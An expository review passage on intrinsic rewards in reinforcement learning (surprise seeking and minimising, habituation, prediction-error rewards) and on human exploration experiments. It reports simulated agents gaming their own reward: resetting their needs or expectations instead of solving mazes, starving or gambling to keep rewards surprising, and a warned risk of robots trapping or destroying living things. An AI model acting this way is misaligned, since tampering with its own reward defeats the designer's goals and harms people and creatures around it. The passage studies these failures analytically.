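Preventing agents from staying in a dark room created a more serious danger. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots trained this way in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, and that without safeguards a robot might trap or destroy living things. People and animals are hard to predict, so an agent that can't ignore them has a reason to restrain them. It might cooperate instead, but only if it expected cooperation to make its future more predictable.

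### Two policies in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) combines the two drives by having two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, applied to what it observes. The Explore policy acts first and receives the negative of Control's reward, so it is rewarded for leaving the agent in a situation where Control can't quickly restore order. Only the second half of Control's turn counts toward the rewards, which gives Control time to do something surprising that reduces surprise later.

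Fickinger and colleagues first show why neither drive works alone. If every observation reveals which state the agent is in, then

entropy of observations = average entropy of what each state shows + entropy of the states visited

Suppose an agent can visit four rooms as often as it likes. Three never change, and the fourth has a television with 10 bits of entropy. An agent that maximises total entropy divides its time among the rooms in proportion to 2^(entropy of the room), so it spends 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%, of its time with the television. An agent that minimises total entropy picks one of the unchanging rooms and stays there.

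When the policies compete, Control can cancel the effect of the television by walking to a dark room before its turn ends. Explore then gains nothing from noise, and can raise the entropy only by making Control end up in many different dark rooms. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the agent will come within one turn's walk of every state. The proof assumes that there is a dark room exactly one turn's walk from anywhere, and that Control can reach it with certainty. The guarantee fails if the noise is inescapable, and it weakens as turns get longer, because the agent can then remain farther from some states.

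In mazes with flashing lights, the combined agent visited all four rooms during training and visited more rooms per episode than the alternatives. RND was distracted by the lights, and SMiRL stayed in dark rooms or turned to face a wall. The combined agent also scored higher than four other methods in three of four Atari games, without training on the score. These are best-case results, because the researchers trained each method six times and compared the best three runs.

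One experiment suggests how an agent could still end up stuck in a dark room. The agent started in a noisy room connected to a dark one, with Control taking the first and last turns. Control learned to go to the dark room. Explore responded by returning to the noisy room and moving as far as possible from the door, so that Control couldn't escape in time. Control then learned to use its first turn to lock the agent in the dark room. Fickinger and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that competition produces complex skills. But if the lock held, the agent would spend the rest of the episode in the dark room.

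Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversarial surprise as preparation for 12 simulated robot tasks. It did better than RND on all four tasks with a robot arm and worse on all four with a four-legged robot. The simulations contain no randomness, so these results do not test the main advantage of adversarial surprise.

### Switching between more surprise and less

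Zhao and colleagues' method, MOSS, trains a single network, with no contest between policies. The network learns to raise surprise in the first half of each episode and lower it in the second, using a separate set of skills for each. MOSS had the best overall results on the 12 tasks. In two Doom scenarios, it also beat an agent trained only to lower surprise, by 510 to 462 and by 63,497 to 51,793. All the agents were trained further on a task reward before the final test, so these scores measure how well the method prepares an agent for a task and are little evidence of how the agent would behave without a task reward.

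Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose the direction. Before each episode, a simple program decides whether the agent will earn surprisal or its negative. It usually picks the option that has worked better so far, but sometimes tries the other. To judge each option, it compares the entropy H of the states visited with that of an agent acting at random:

score = |H − H_random| / H_random

If random behaviour has an entropy of 20, an agent that raises entropy to 22 scores 0.1 and one that lowers it to 8 scores 0.6. The program would favour lowering surprise, because the agent can lower entropy more than it can raise it.

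The adaptive agent learned to raise surprise in Maze and lower it in Tetris, and did well in both. On a 32 by 32 Butterflies grid, it lowered surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. On a 10 by 10 grid, it learned to avoid them. Random movement already caught most of the butterflies there, so catching the rest changed the entropy no more than avoiding them did. On the large grid, the agent avoided the butterflies when there were many, caught nearly all of them when there were very few, and switched between catching and avoiding them at intermediate numbers. The agent does whatever changes entropy most, which may not be what the designer wants.

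Controlling entropy also had little to do with playing well in simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, where an agent trained on the score produced about as much entropy as one acting at random. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimiser scored zero. Fickinger and colleagues, however, had found Freeway well suited to SMiRL, because avoiding surprise meant avoiding cars. The two groups used different learning programs and settings, which may determine whether the agent learns to cross safely or never leaves the kerb.

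Hugessen and colleagues did not test their adaptive agent with a television, but their formula suggests that it would get stuck watching one. Suppose random behaviour in a quiet house has an entropy of 20, standing still has 15 and watching television has 60. Standing still scores 0.25 and watching television scores 2, so the agent chooses to raise surprise by watching television. In a noisy house with one silent cupboard, hiding in the cupboard could get the highest score. Planning further ahead wouldn't help with the television. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep a random display running, and finds that a surprisal reward still favours doing so when the agent values the future almost as much as the present.

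Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. They propose a single reward that covers both directions:

reward = information gain − λ × entropy that would remain if the agent knew how its world works

With λ at 0.5, the agent in the earlier example earns 0 from the lamp, −0.5 from each toss of the coin, and 3 from the first reading of the dial, with 0 from later readings. It therefore reads the dial and avoids the coin, which means it makes neither of the usual mistakes. But once it knows the digit, it has no reason to do anything except stay away from the coin.

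Their program, PRIME, used a visit count instead of information gain, because their measure of information gain came out close to zero. It caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, more than RND or SMiRL. In the maze, it reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its best, but in only 4% by the end of training. Every other agent without a task reward also stopped reaching the exit late in training. Furutanpey and Dustdar say their theory predicts this decline in an agent that has finished learning, and they suggest starting task training from the version saved at its peak.

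## Rewards that adapt to what the agent expects

Surprisal and novelty ignore whether an outcome is good or bad. An agent can also judge outcomes by how good they are compared with a standard that shifts as the agent gets used to them. People seem to do this. A new car, for example, pleases its owner for a while and then becomes ordinary. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked why this habit might be useful. They gave simulated agents a reward that depended on expectations and aspirations, and these agents found more food than agents rewarded only for food. But similar rewards can lead an agent to avoid food, starve itself between meals or gamble. Whether they do depends largely on how the reward treats disappointment and whether the agent can influence its own expectations.

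### Three ways to reward a meal

The agents lived on grids of 7 by 7 squares with walls, one square of food and a few harmful squares. Standing on the food gave a task reward of 1, and an empty square gave 0. Each agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward that follows each action in each square. It learned from

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

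where r is the task reward, Q is the current estimate for the action the agent has just taken, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The expectation term, r − Q, resembles a reward prediction error but leaves out the value of the next state. It shrinks as the agent gets used to the food, while the comparison term, r − ρ, stays the same. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, with a range of aspiration levels, on 100 versions of each world. They judged each combination by the task reward the agent collected in its lifetime.

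| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay on it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, but eating sends the agent to a random square (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an agent earns −0.95 on an empty square. Every untried square starts with a value of 0, and the value of the visited square drops below that, so the agent moves on. An agent that learns only from task reward gives all empty squares a value of 0 and wanders among them until it happens to reach the food.

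Expectation helped most when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1 on each term in use, the food square reaches a value of 100 for an agent that learns from task reward, 5 for one that compares its reward with 0.95, and 1.04 for one that uses both expectation and comparison. When the food disappears, the agent keeps returning to the old square until that square's value has fallen far enough. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of 1.04 falls to zero after about 7 visits without food, and the value of 5 after about 51. The value of 100 takes almost 700 visits to halve.

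The scores somewhat overstate the method's advantage. Dubey and colleagues report the score of the best agent of each kind, apparently on the same 100 grids they used to choose its settings. In the world with moving food, the standard deviation was more than 500 for every kind of agent in the table, so the difference between 2,846 and 2,669 is much less certain than the difference between either score and 840. The agent that learned from task reward also explored poorly because it relied on occasional random moves. In a test with ten slot machines, a standard method that favours rarely tried machines earned 4,876, the best comparing agent earned 4,796, and an agent using task reward alone earned 4,384.

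*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) adds a pain signal to a similar reward. In a changing world, an agent with chronic pain adapted faster than one with normal pain, but reaching the food only brought its simulated well-being back to about zero.

### Agents that avoided food or settled for nothing

On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, rewarding the agent by comparison alone went wrong. Dubey and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version in which eating always sent the agent back to its starting square. The reward on that square was slightly below the aspiration level, so the square's estimated value fell a little further after each meal. Eventually the agent began to avoid the food because eating led back to that square. It lingered on nearby squares, and from the square next to the food it took three steps to reach the food instead of one.

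Adding the expectation term prevented this. Once the agent expected something bad at the starting square, getting 0 there counted as better than expected, which raised the square's value again. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also worked.

An aspiration level can also be too low. If it is −0.1, the agent earns 0.1 for standing on an empty square. That is better than the 0 it initially expects everywhere else, so it has no reason to leave and will probably never find the food.

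Both failures are mistakes in learning, because an agent with full knowledge would still go to the food. If the agent's life never ends, subtracting ρ from every reward lowers the value of every way of behaving by the same amount, ρ/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change which is best. With ρ at −0.1 and γ at 0.99, staying on an empty square forever is worth 10, and staying on the food is worth 110. In a row of four squares, Dubey and colleagues saw an agent with too high an aspiration level develop an aversion to food, then lose it as it kept learning.

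Other agents earned plenty of task reward but always fell short of their standard. In one test, the best of ten slot machines gave an average reward of 1, and the others gave between 0.87 and 0.97. All the agents that Dubey and colleagues compared on task reward and aspiration earned about 4,790, so comparing rewards with an aspiration level brought no benefit. The agent with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 fell short of it by about 2.5 on an average pull, and no machine could have met that level on average.

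In another test, the machines' average payouts drifted at random. The best-performing agent had an aspiration level that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, reaching about 26.5 by the end, although its average payout was only about 6.9. It earned 34,609 in total, versus 32,220 for an agent that learned from task reward, but the reward it learned from kept falling. Dubey and colleagues treat that reward as a crude stand-in for happiness and suggest that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy.

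### When habituation changes what is best

These agents were still learning, so their scores don't show what a habituating agent would do if it already knew its world. A short calculation, which does not come from any of the published work, answers this for a simple baseline. Let the agent earn

u = r − b

next b = b + α × u

where b is the baseline and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it moves. If α is 0.5 and the baseline starts at 0, a steady task reward of 1 gives the agent 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total that approaches 2. Each u equals the change in the baseline divided by α, so adding them up gives

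sum of u = (last b − first b) / α

Everything in between cancels, so an agent that counts every step of a finite life equally cares only about where its baseline ends up. If its baseline starts at 0, payments of 1, 2 and 3 give it a total reward of 4.25, while payments of 3, 2 and 2 give it only 3.75, although they add up to more money. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments even when their total income was lower, and similarly explains the preference by a reward for prediction error.

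The result is different for an agent that discounts an endless future. Write R, B and U for the discounted totals of r, b and u, and b₀ for the first baseline. The next baseline is (1 − α)b + αr, so

B − b₀ = γ(1 − α)B + γαR

Solving for B and subtracting it from R gives

U = R − B = ((1 − γ)R − b₀) / (1 − γ(1 − α))

The agent can't change its initial baseline b₀, so the policy that maximizes task reward also maximizes adapted reward. Habituation reduces the reward the agent receives but doesn't change its best policy. In a finite life, the best policy can change because the agent can end with a high baseline and avoid the disappointments that would have followed.

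A single baseline therefore doesn't stop an agent from being attracted to noise. Suppose the reward being adapted is surprisal, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Habituation reduces the value of tossing a fair coin forever from 10 bits to 1.8, but watching the lamp is still worth 0, so the agent keeps tossing. Once the agent is used to the coin, tossing gives it no more reward on average, but switching to the lamp would bring a penalty until the baseline came down.

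To remove the attraction, the agent needs a separate baseline for each source, so that it subtracts the coin's expected surprisal only at the coin. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agents did something similar by subtracting the variance they expected in each situation. But if an agent's task reward also had separate baselines, food would stop being rewarding once the agent expected it.

A single baseline also matters if the agent has another reward that doesn't habituate. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.5, the formula multiplies R by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, so the task reward shrinks about fiftyfold relative to the other reward. In the earlier maze example, a practised agent received an average of 0.01 per step from the task, so the television had to give more than that to draw it away. If only the task reward habituated, the television would need to give only about 0.0002. Slower habituation does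 less harm. With α at 0.01, the task reward shrinks only by half.

The review *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) uses "habituation" more strictly. It shows that a linear system whose rules don't change over time can't habituate, and it distinguishes habituation from adaptation, in which a system gradually cancels a constant disturbance. The baseline above is linear, so in this stricter sense it adapts but does not habituate. Its linearity also preserves the order of the agent's preferences, while a reward that treats good and bad surprises differently can change them.

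### Starving for the sake of relief

Suppose a designer wants to reward an agent for pleasant surprises without penalising it for disappointments. The agent earns u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.5 and a baseline that starts at 0, steady food again earns the agent a total of 2 and then nothing.

If the agent eats only at every other step, its baseline settles at 1/3 before each meal and 2/3 after it. Each meal then brings a surprise of 2/3, so the agent receives an average reward of 1/3 per step indefinitely. With γ at 0.99, this gives a discounted total of about 33, compared with 2 for eating at every step. The agent therefore goes without food half the time to keep its meals surprising. Other schedules give less reward. For example, fasting for two steps between meals, or eating twice between fasts, gives about 0.29 per step.

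The agent may know exactly when each meal will come, but the meal still counts as a surprise because the baseline is a running average that doesn't use this knowledge. A better baseline would predict the alternation and remove the reward, but the agent could then turn to something unpredictable, such as a gamble. The table shows long-run averages per step with α = 0.5. The gamble yields 0 or −10 with equal probability.

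| What the agent earns | Steady 1 | Alternating 0 and 1 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Task reward minus baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive surprises only | 0 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Size of the surprise, good or bad | 0 | 0.67 | 5 |

An agent that earns reward only for positive surprises prefers a gamble it can never win to a steady income. When it gambles, its baseline falls to about −5, so losing nothing counts as a positive surprise. The second row is zero everywhere because the baseline eventually reaches the average payoff, whatever that is, but discounting still makes the steady income best, as the formula for U shows.

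Counting disappointments in full would stop the agent from starving itself, since each fast would cost it as much as the next meal pays. Counting them at a reduced weight λ would not, because alternation would still pay (1 − λ)/3 per step and steady food would still pay nothing. The designer could also add some ordinary task reward, with weight w. Steady food then pays w per step and alternation pays w/2 + (1 − λ)/3, so the agent eats steadily only if

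w > 2(1 − λ)/3

If disappointments don't count at all, w has to be more than two-thirds.

### Seeking errors of either sign

*Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) deliberately uses the size of the error as a reward. Its method, QXplore, trains two policies. One learns the task from task reward. The other is rewarded with the absolute reward prediction error of the first policy's value estimates, so it looks for situations where those estimates are wrong. Both learn from the experience they collect. After training, a designer can use the task policy and discard the error-seeking one, whose undesirable behavior then matters only through the data it gathered.

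QXplore worked well on several simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged runner got no reward until it had moved five units forward, which took several hundred steps. QXplore did about as well there as random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus used to explore Montezuma's Revenge. It did much better than RND in three tasks where a robot arm had to move an object to a target that changed from one attempt to the next. RND found more reward than chance in only the easiest of these. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that prediction errors, unlike novelty, helped the arm discover how the reward depended on the target.

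An error-seeking agent can explore even before it finds any reward. At that stage, a value estimate of zero everywhere would be exactly right, but neural networks give slightly wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs, even when the right answer is always the same. These errors attract the agent to new places, much as the RND bonus does. They can be positive or negative, which may be why a version of QXplore that sought only better-than-expected outcomes could solve the running task but did much worse.

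Late in training, when the task policy reliably reached the reward, the error seeker began to stop just short of the line where the reward started, or to jump back and forth across it. Both behaviours earned less task reward but produced larger errors. The agent at the room boundary in Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly, but it exploited randomness in the controls. Here, a perfect value estimate would give no error on either side of the line, so the likely cause is that a network has trouble representing a sudden jump in value.

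Rewarding the size of the error also makes bad outcomes attractive. In another running task, the agent lost 1 point per step if it strayed from its starting area but could earn 100 per step farther out. The losses increased the error, which drew the agent outwards, and it quickly found the large reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that this tendency makes exploration risky where failures have real consequences. The agent could also waste time in a world with many large penalties that lead to no reward.

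Because an absolute error is never negative, an agent that adds up its errors has a reason to keep going. If finishing a task gives one error of 5, while wandering gives an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, then wandering earns 10 and finishing earns 5. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes this problem and has the agent seek the largest single error instead of the sum. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, do the same with the update

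value = max(error now, γ × value of the next step)

They also let the agent switch between its exploring and task policies at every step, depending on which could gain more. The method helped most where every action carried a penalty, so that an ordinary agent might learn to do nothing. On one such task, swinging a pendulum upright, a standard learning program did not reach the goal in any of its 20 runs, but it did once the method was added.

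A slot machine attracts an agent of this kind. If the machine pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, the agent can learn that the average is 50 and still be wrong by 50 every time. A television showing static doesn't directly attract the agent, because the pictures don't affect its reward. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards could trap their exploring policy. Seeking the largest single error doesn't prevent this, because that error may well come from the slot machine.

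### Lowering one's own expectations

So far the baseline has moved only in response to rewards. Now suppose the agent with the simple baseline can press a button that resets the baseline to 0. Pressing takes one step, during which the agent doesn't eat and earns u = −b as usual. If the agent alternates between eating and pressing, it earns 1 and then −0.5, for an average of 0.25 per step. Eating twice between presses gives the same average, but if it only eats, its reward eventually falls to nothing. The agent therefore gives up a third or half of its food to keep its expectations low. If it could set the baseline to −10 instead, it would earn far more.

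The total reward no longer depends only on the first and last baselines, because each reset lowers the baseline without reducing the agent's reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for learning can get more reward by forgetting. The designer could cancel the gain from each reset by subtracting the drop in the baseline, divided by α, from the agent's reward.

Homeostatic rewards are based on drives like hunger, and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that maximising this reward is mathematically equivalent to keeping the body close to its set points. When a need grows back, the agent receives a penalty equal to the reward it gained by relieving it, so its total reward can't exceed the drive it started with.

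*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used small simulated mazes to test whether this limit makes tampering pointless. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The drive was the sum of their squares, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 per episode from relief. Reaching the goal added a separate task reward of up to 1.

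Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. In a second maze task, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none. In a comparison on the first task, a satisfaction signal that the agent could tamper with was worse than none. Agents that could reset their needs succeeded in 1 of 20 runs, while agents with no needs succeeded in 11.

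The agents kept acting almost at random, even though solving the maze could have earned them more reward. An episode that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0.75, and on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked for each task, some successful route earned more. Under the best policy, an agent would reset its needs once or twice and then solve the maze.

A likely reason is that the resets removed the hints that the needs were meant to provide. Picking up the key when the need is at 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25. But an agent acting at random presses the reset about once every seven steps. At one of the growth rates in the experiment, this would typically keep the need around 0.04, so picking up the key would give a reward of less than 0.002. A penalty of 0.1 per press led the agent to complete the task again in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did not. Limiting the total reward therefore ensured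 that an ideal agent would finish the task, but not that an ordinary learner would.

Gershman's agent, which pursues better-than-expected reward, raises the issue in a more general form. If the agent's value estimates stay fixed while it plans, the discounted prediction errors cancel in the same way as the changes in a baseline:

expected discounted sum of prediction errors = V − V_est

where V is the value the agent will really obtain from its present state and V_est is its estimate. It can raise this difference by doing better or by expecting less. Gershman also considers mixing prediction errors with ordinary value, which gives

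V − (1 − w) × V_est

where w is the weight on ordinary value. If w is 0.1, lowering the estimate by 1 is worth as much as 0.9 of real value.

Gershman thinks such an agent would find it hard to deceive itself, and adds that it would lose value if it learned slowly to keep its errors large. This is persuasive, since an agent that knows less will usually act worse, but it doesn't cover a reset that lowers the agent's expectations and leaves its skills intact. Gershman suggests that people may differ in w, which could determine how prone they are to deceive themselves.

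An agent can also protect its expectations by choosing what to find out. If its estimate is too high, learning the truth will produce negative errors, which gives it a reason to avoid information. Gershman connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. An agent whose estimate is too low should seek information instead. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose an option that always gave food or one that gave it half the time. They preferred the uncertain option if coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, but strongly preferred the certain one if the lights gave no information. To explain this, Gershman has to suppose that the pigeons underestimated the value of the uncertain option, perhaps because of the delay between the light and the food.

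### An error that learning cannot cancel

Drug addiction may involve a reward that never habituates. Brief bursts of dopamine in the brain seem to signal reward prediction errors. Food produces a burst when it is unexpected, but once an animal has learned that a tone predicts the food, the burst comes at the tone instead. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled this by adding a surge, D, to the prediction error. For a delay of one step,

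δ = max( γ(r + V(s′)) − V(s) + D, D )

Without the surge D, learning raises V(s), the value of the state before the reward, until the error is zero. With D, the error can never fall below D, so every dose raises V(s) further. In the simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, each dose would add at least 0.0025 to the value, so 400 doses would add at least 1. In the model, people therefore start taking the drug for its ordinary reward and continue because of the surge.

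In the model, a large enough alternative reward can still compete with the drug, but it has to be larger the longer the drug use has gone on. Redish suggests this is why vouchers for staying off cocaine work only partly, and predicts they will work best early in the transition to addiction. A rise in price also reduces drug use less than it reduces demand for natural rewards. In rats that had learned to associate a signal with cocaine, dopamine rose at both the signal and the drug, as the model predicts.

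Redish considered it very unlikely that values really grow without limit, since the brain has ways to compensate. In a second version of the model, each dose reduced the effect of dopamine by 1%. Values then stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar.

The model also made a sharper prediction about an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and the tone and a light are then presented together before the food, the animal learns little or nothing about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In the model, cocaine always produces an error, so animals given cocaine instead of food should still learn about the light.

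Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this prediction and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. This counts against an error that learning can never cancel. It also fits poorly with the second version of the model, in which dopamine would still have 37% of its original effect after 100 doses, enough for some learning about the light. Dopamine surges may still contribute to addiction in other ways, and Redish never claimed that they were its only cause. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly that current models, including those based on prediction errors, may not match how people experience addiction.

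*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, applied the idea to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows longer as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or its own tail. They added a "drug" seed that gave either 1.5 or 6 times as much reward as an ordinary seed but made the snake grow by 4 or 8 squares instead of 1. Agents trained with these seeds received less total reward than agents trained with drug seeds that had no effect. They also ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant.

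This addiction differs from the one in Redish's model. The drug seed gives a large immediate reward and does harm later. A good enough learner could estimate both correctly, and the prediction error would then disappear. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents got stuck on a mediocre strategy and that better exploration could fix this. In Redish's model, by contrast, more experience with the drug makes the problem worse.

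## How people behave with random stimuli and in empty rooms

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) put something like a noisy TV into a maze of pictures. Many participants kept going back to it, although researchers had long believed that people, unlike curious machines, don't get stuck on noise. Their choices looked more like a search for novelty than for surprise or information gain. In another experiment, people who could choose what to learn seemed to prefer tasks on which they were making progress, though some spent much of their time on a task that nobody could learn. In a third, students sitting alone in a bare room gave themselves electric shocks, and psychologists still disagree about why.

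### Fifty random pictures

Participants in the maze saw one picture at a time, with three grey disks below it, and clicked a disk to move to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal. At each, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap, from which people had to return to the start of the path. The remaining disk usually did nothing, but at the fourth picture it led to one of 50 further pictures at random. At each of those 50, one disk led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

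Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that two were practically impossible to reach. The value of the reachable goal varied at random from person to person. Participants who had found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to look for a better one, unlike those who had found the 4-franc goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed the choices of 57 people, after leaving out two who didn't finish and four who took more than three times as long as their group's average. These exclusions may hide the most extreme cases. During the search for the first goal, people learned to avoid the traps, and the share of time they spent among the random pictures rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second.

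In the later rounds, people who had found a less valuable goal searched longer and spent more of their time among the random pictures. A January 2025 preprint of the study, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, reports both correlations as about −0.5. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get noticeably shorter from the second round to the fifth. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept visiting the random pictures. The median search took fewer than 100 clicks, but someone who knew the way and went straight to the goal needed only five or six.

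Most participants knew the way. Each link on the path appeared in at least 75% of the maps they drew afterwards, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly. When shown one of the random pictures, 28% connected it to the fourth picture on the path. Half of those people had never made that move, so they must have worked out how the random part was connected.

### Comparing the drives

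The maze separates three of the intrinsic rewards well. Someone who knows that the 50 random pictures are equally likely still gets log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of surprisal from every random click, but no more information gain. The study measured novelty as

novelty = −log₂(share of all views so far that went to this picture)

This reward doesn't run out either. If someone visited all 58 pictures outside the goals equally often, each would have a share of 1/58 and a novelty of 5.9 bits, however long the person went on, whereas a bonus of 1/√n would fade. But a novelty seeker who stays among the random pictures makes the path rarer and so more rewarding, which gives them a reason to leave that a surprise seeker doesn't have.

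In the study's *Supplementary materials*, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with each of these rewards and no interest in money.

| Agent | Median clicks to the first goal | Time among the random pictures in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Fell |
| Novelty | 68 | Rose |
| Surprisal | 74 | Rose, and by the fifth round more than half of the agents failed to leave within 3,000 clicks |
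| Random clicking | 236 | Stayed very low |

To model people, the researchers combined each intrinsic reward with an interest in money. They fitted the models to two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. Novelty best described most people's choices, whichever goal they had found, and information gain came second. The novelty model correctly predicted just over 40% of people's clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. All the models allowed for imperfect memory, which can keep information gain from running out, so forgetting alone probably doesn't explain why novelty did better.

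The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe such models as tools for summarising data more than as theories of the mind. They also fitted the balance between money and novelty separately for each reward group. The model therefore describes how hopes of a better reward affected exploration, but it didn't predict the effect in advance.

Whether people were making a mistake is also debatable. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that the 2-franc group had good reason to keep searching, but argue that the group searched the random part too much. Yet that part offered 150 combinations of picture and disk, and a participant might reasonably have suspected that one of them led to a better goal. The 4-franc group is a clearer case of a mistake, but those participants earned 20 francs however long they took, so they lost only time by looking around. The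 study did not test whether people would stay away from the random pictures if each click cost them money.

The experiment also doesn't show that people would watch static passively, because participants chose when to see the next picture, as the maze agent did with its remote control. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this with endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos even when they have more rewarding things to do.

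### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose what to learn. They saw cartoon monsters from four families, guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and found out at once whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the computer chose the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

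Everyone practised 15 times with each family and then made 250 guesses with whichever families they liked. The researchers told about half the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The others were free to do as they pleased.

| Family | Share of guesses, told to learn | Share of guesses, free choice |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
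| Combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People told to learn about all four families spent the most time on the one they couldn't learn, about 92 guesses each. The instructions probably encouraged this by implying that there was something to learn about each family. This group still learned more, with 88 of 196 people mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 186 in the other group.

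To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score that changed from guess to guess:

score = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × recent progress

Recent success is how often the person was right in the last 15 guesses about that family, and recent progress is the change between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The model was more likely to choose a family with a higher score. The weights w₁ and w₂ varied between people. For more than 70% of people in each group, this model did better than one with only success or only progress, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

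People who were free to choose tended to prefer families in which they were often right, while those who had to learn tended to prefer families in which they were often wrong. The instructions had no such effect on the weight for progress. Its average was only slightly above zero in both groups, and it varied so much that many people must have had negative weights, meaning that they avoided families in which they were improving. Progress therefore helps to predict what people choose, but the results don't show that everyone seeks it.

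Those who did seek progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. Of the progress seekers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. After about 80 guesses, the others increasingly chose the random family, while the progress seekers didn't. Because the researchers sorted people by the choices they had made, differences in ability could explain part of the gap in mastery.

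So few guesses make it hard for anyone to recognise a lack of progress. If every guess has an even chance of being right, the success rates in the two parts of a run of 15 typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone. Learning Progress Monitoring, whose designers cite this study, deals with the same problem by learning what error to expect.

### Looking for a reward and learning a skill

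The two studies seem to disagree, because learning progress is closely related to information gain, which did worse than novelty in the maze. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their result to hold for measures of progress too. But their participants were looking for money, while Ten and colleagues' were practising skills. *Novelty is not surprise* had already suggested that this difference in goals matters. It is sensible for someone who knows that a reward exists, but not where it is, to look in the least visited places, while someone who has to draw an accurate map may do better going where they are most uncertain.

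Novelty also probably had less effect on people's choices among the monsters, since everyone had already met all four families 15 times, whereas many of the 50 random pictures in the maze could stay rare for a long time. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* gave people few instructions and no external reward, and found that expected learning progress and novelty both guided what they explored. The results therefore conflict only if a single drive has to explain all human exploration.

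Psychologists also mean different things by learning progress. According to *The Curious U*, several distinct mechanisms could count as following it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that one common formula may work poorly because it does not take the absolute value of the change. They call for experiments that can tell the versions apart.

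These studies test which quantity best describes human choices, but a machine with the same drive might still behave badly. The simulated agents that sought only novelty spent more and more time among the random pictures. People also wanted money and kept returning to the goal, so a designer who copied only their novelty drive would leave out part of what got them to the end of the experiment.

### Alone with an electric shock

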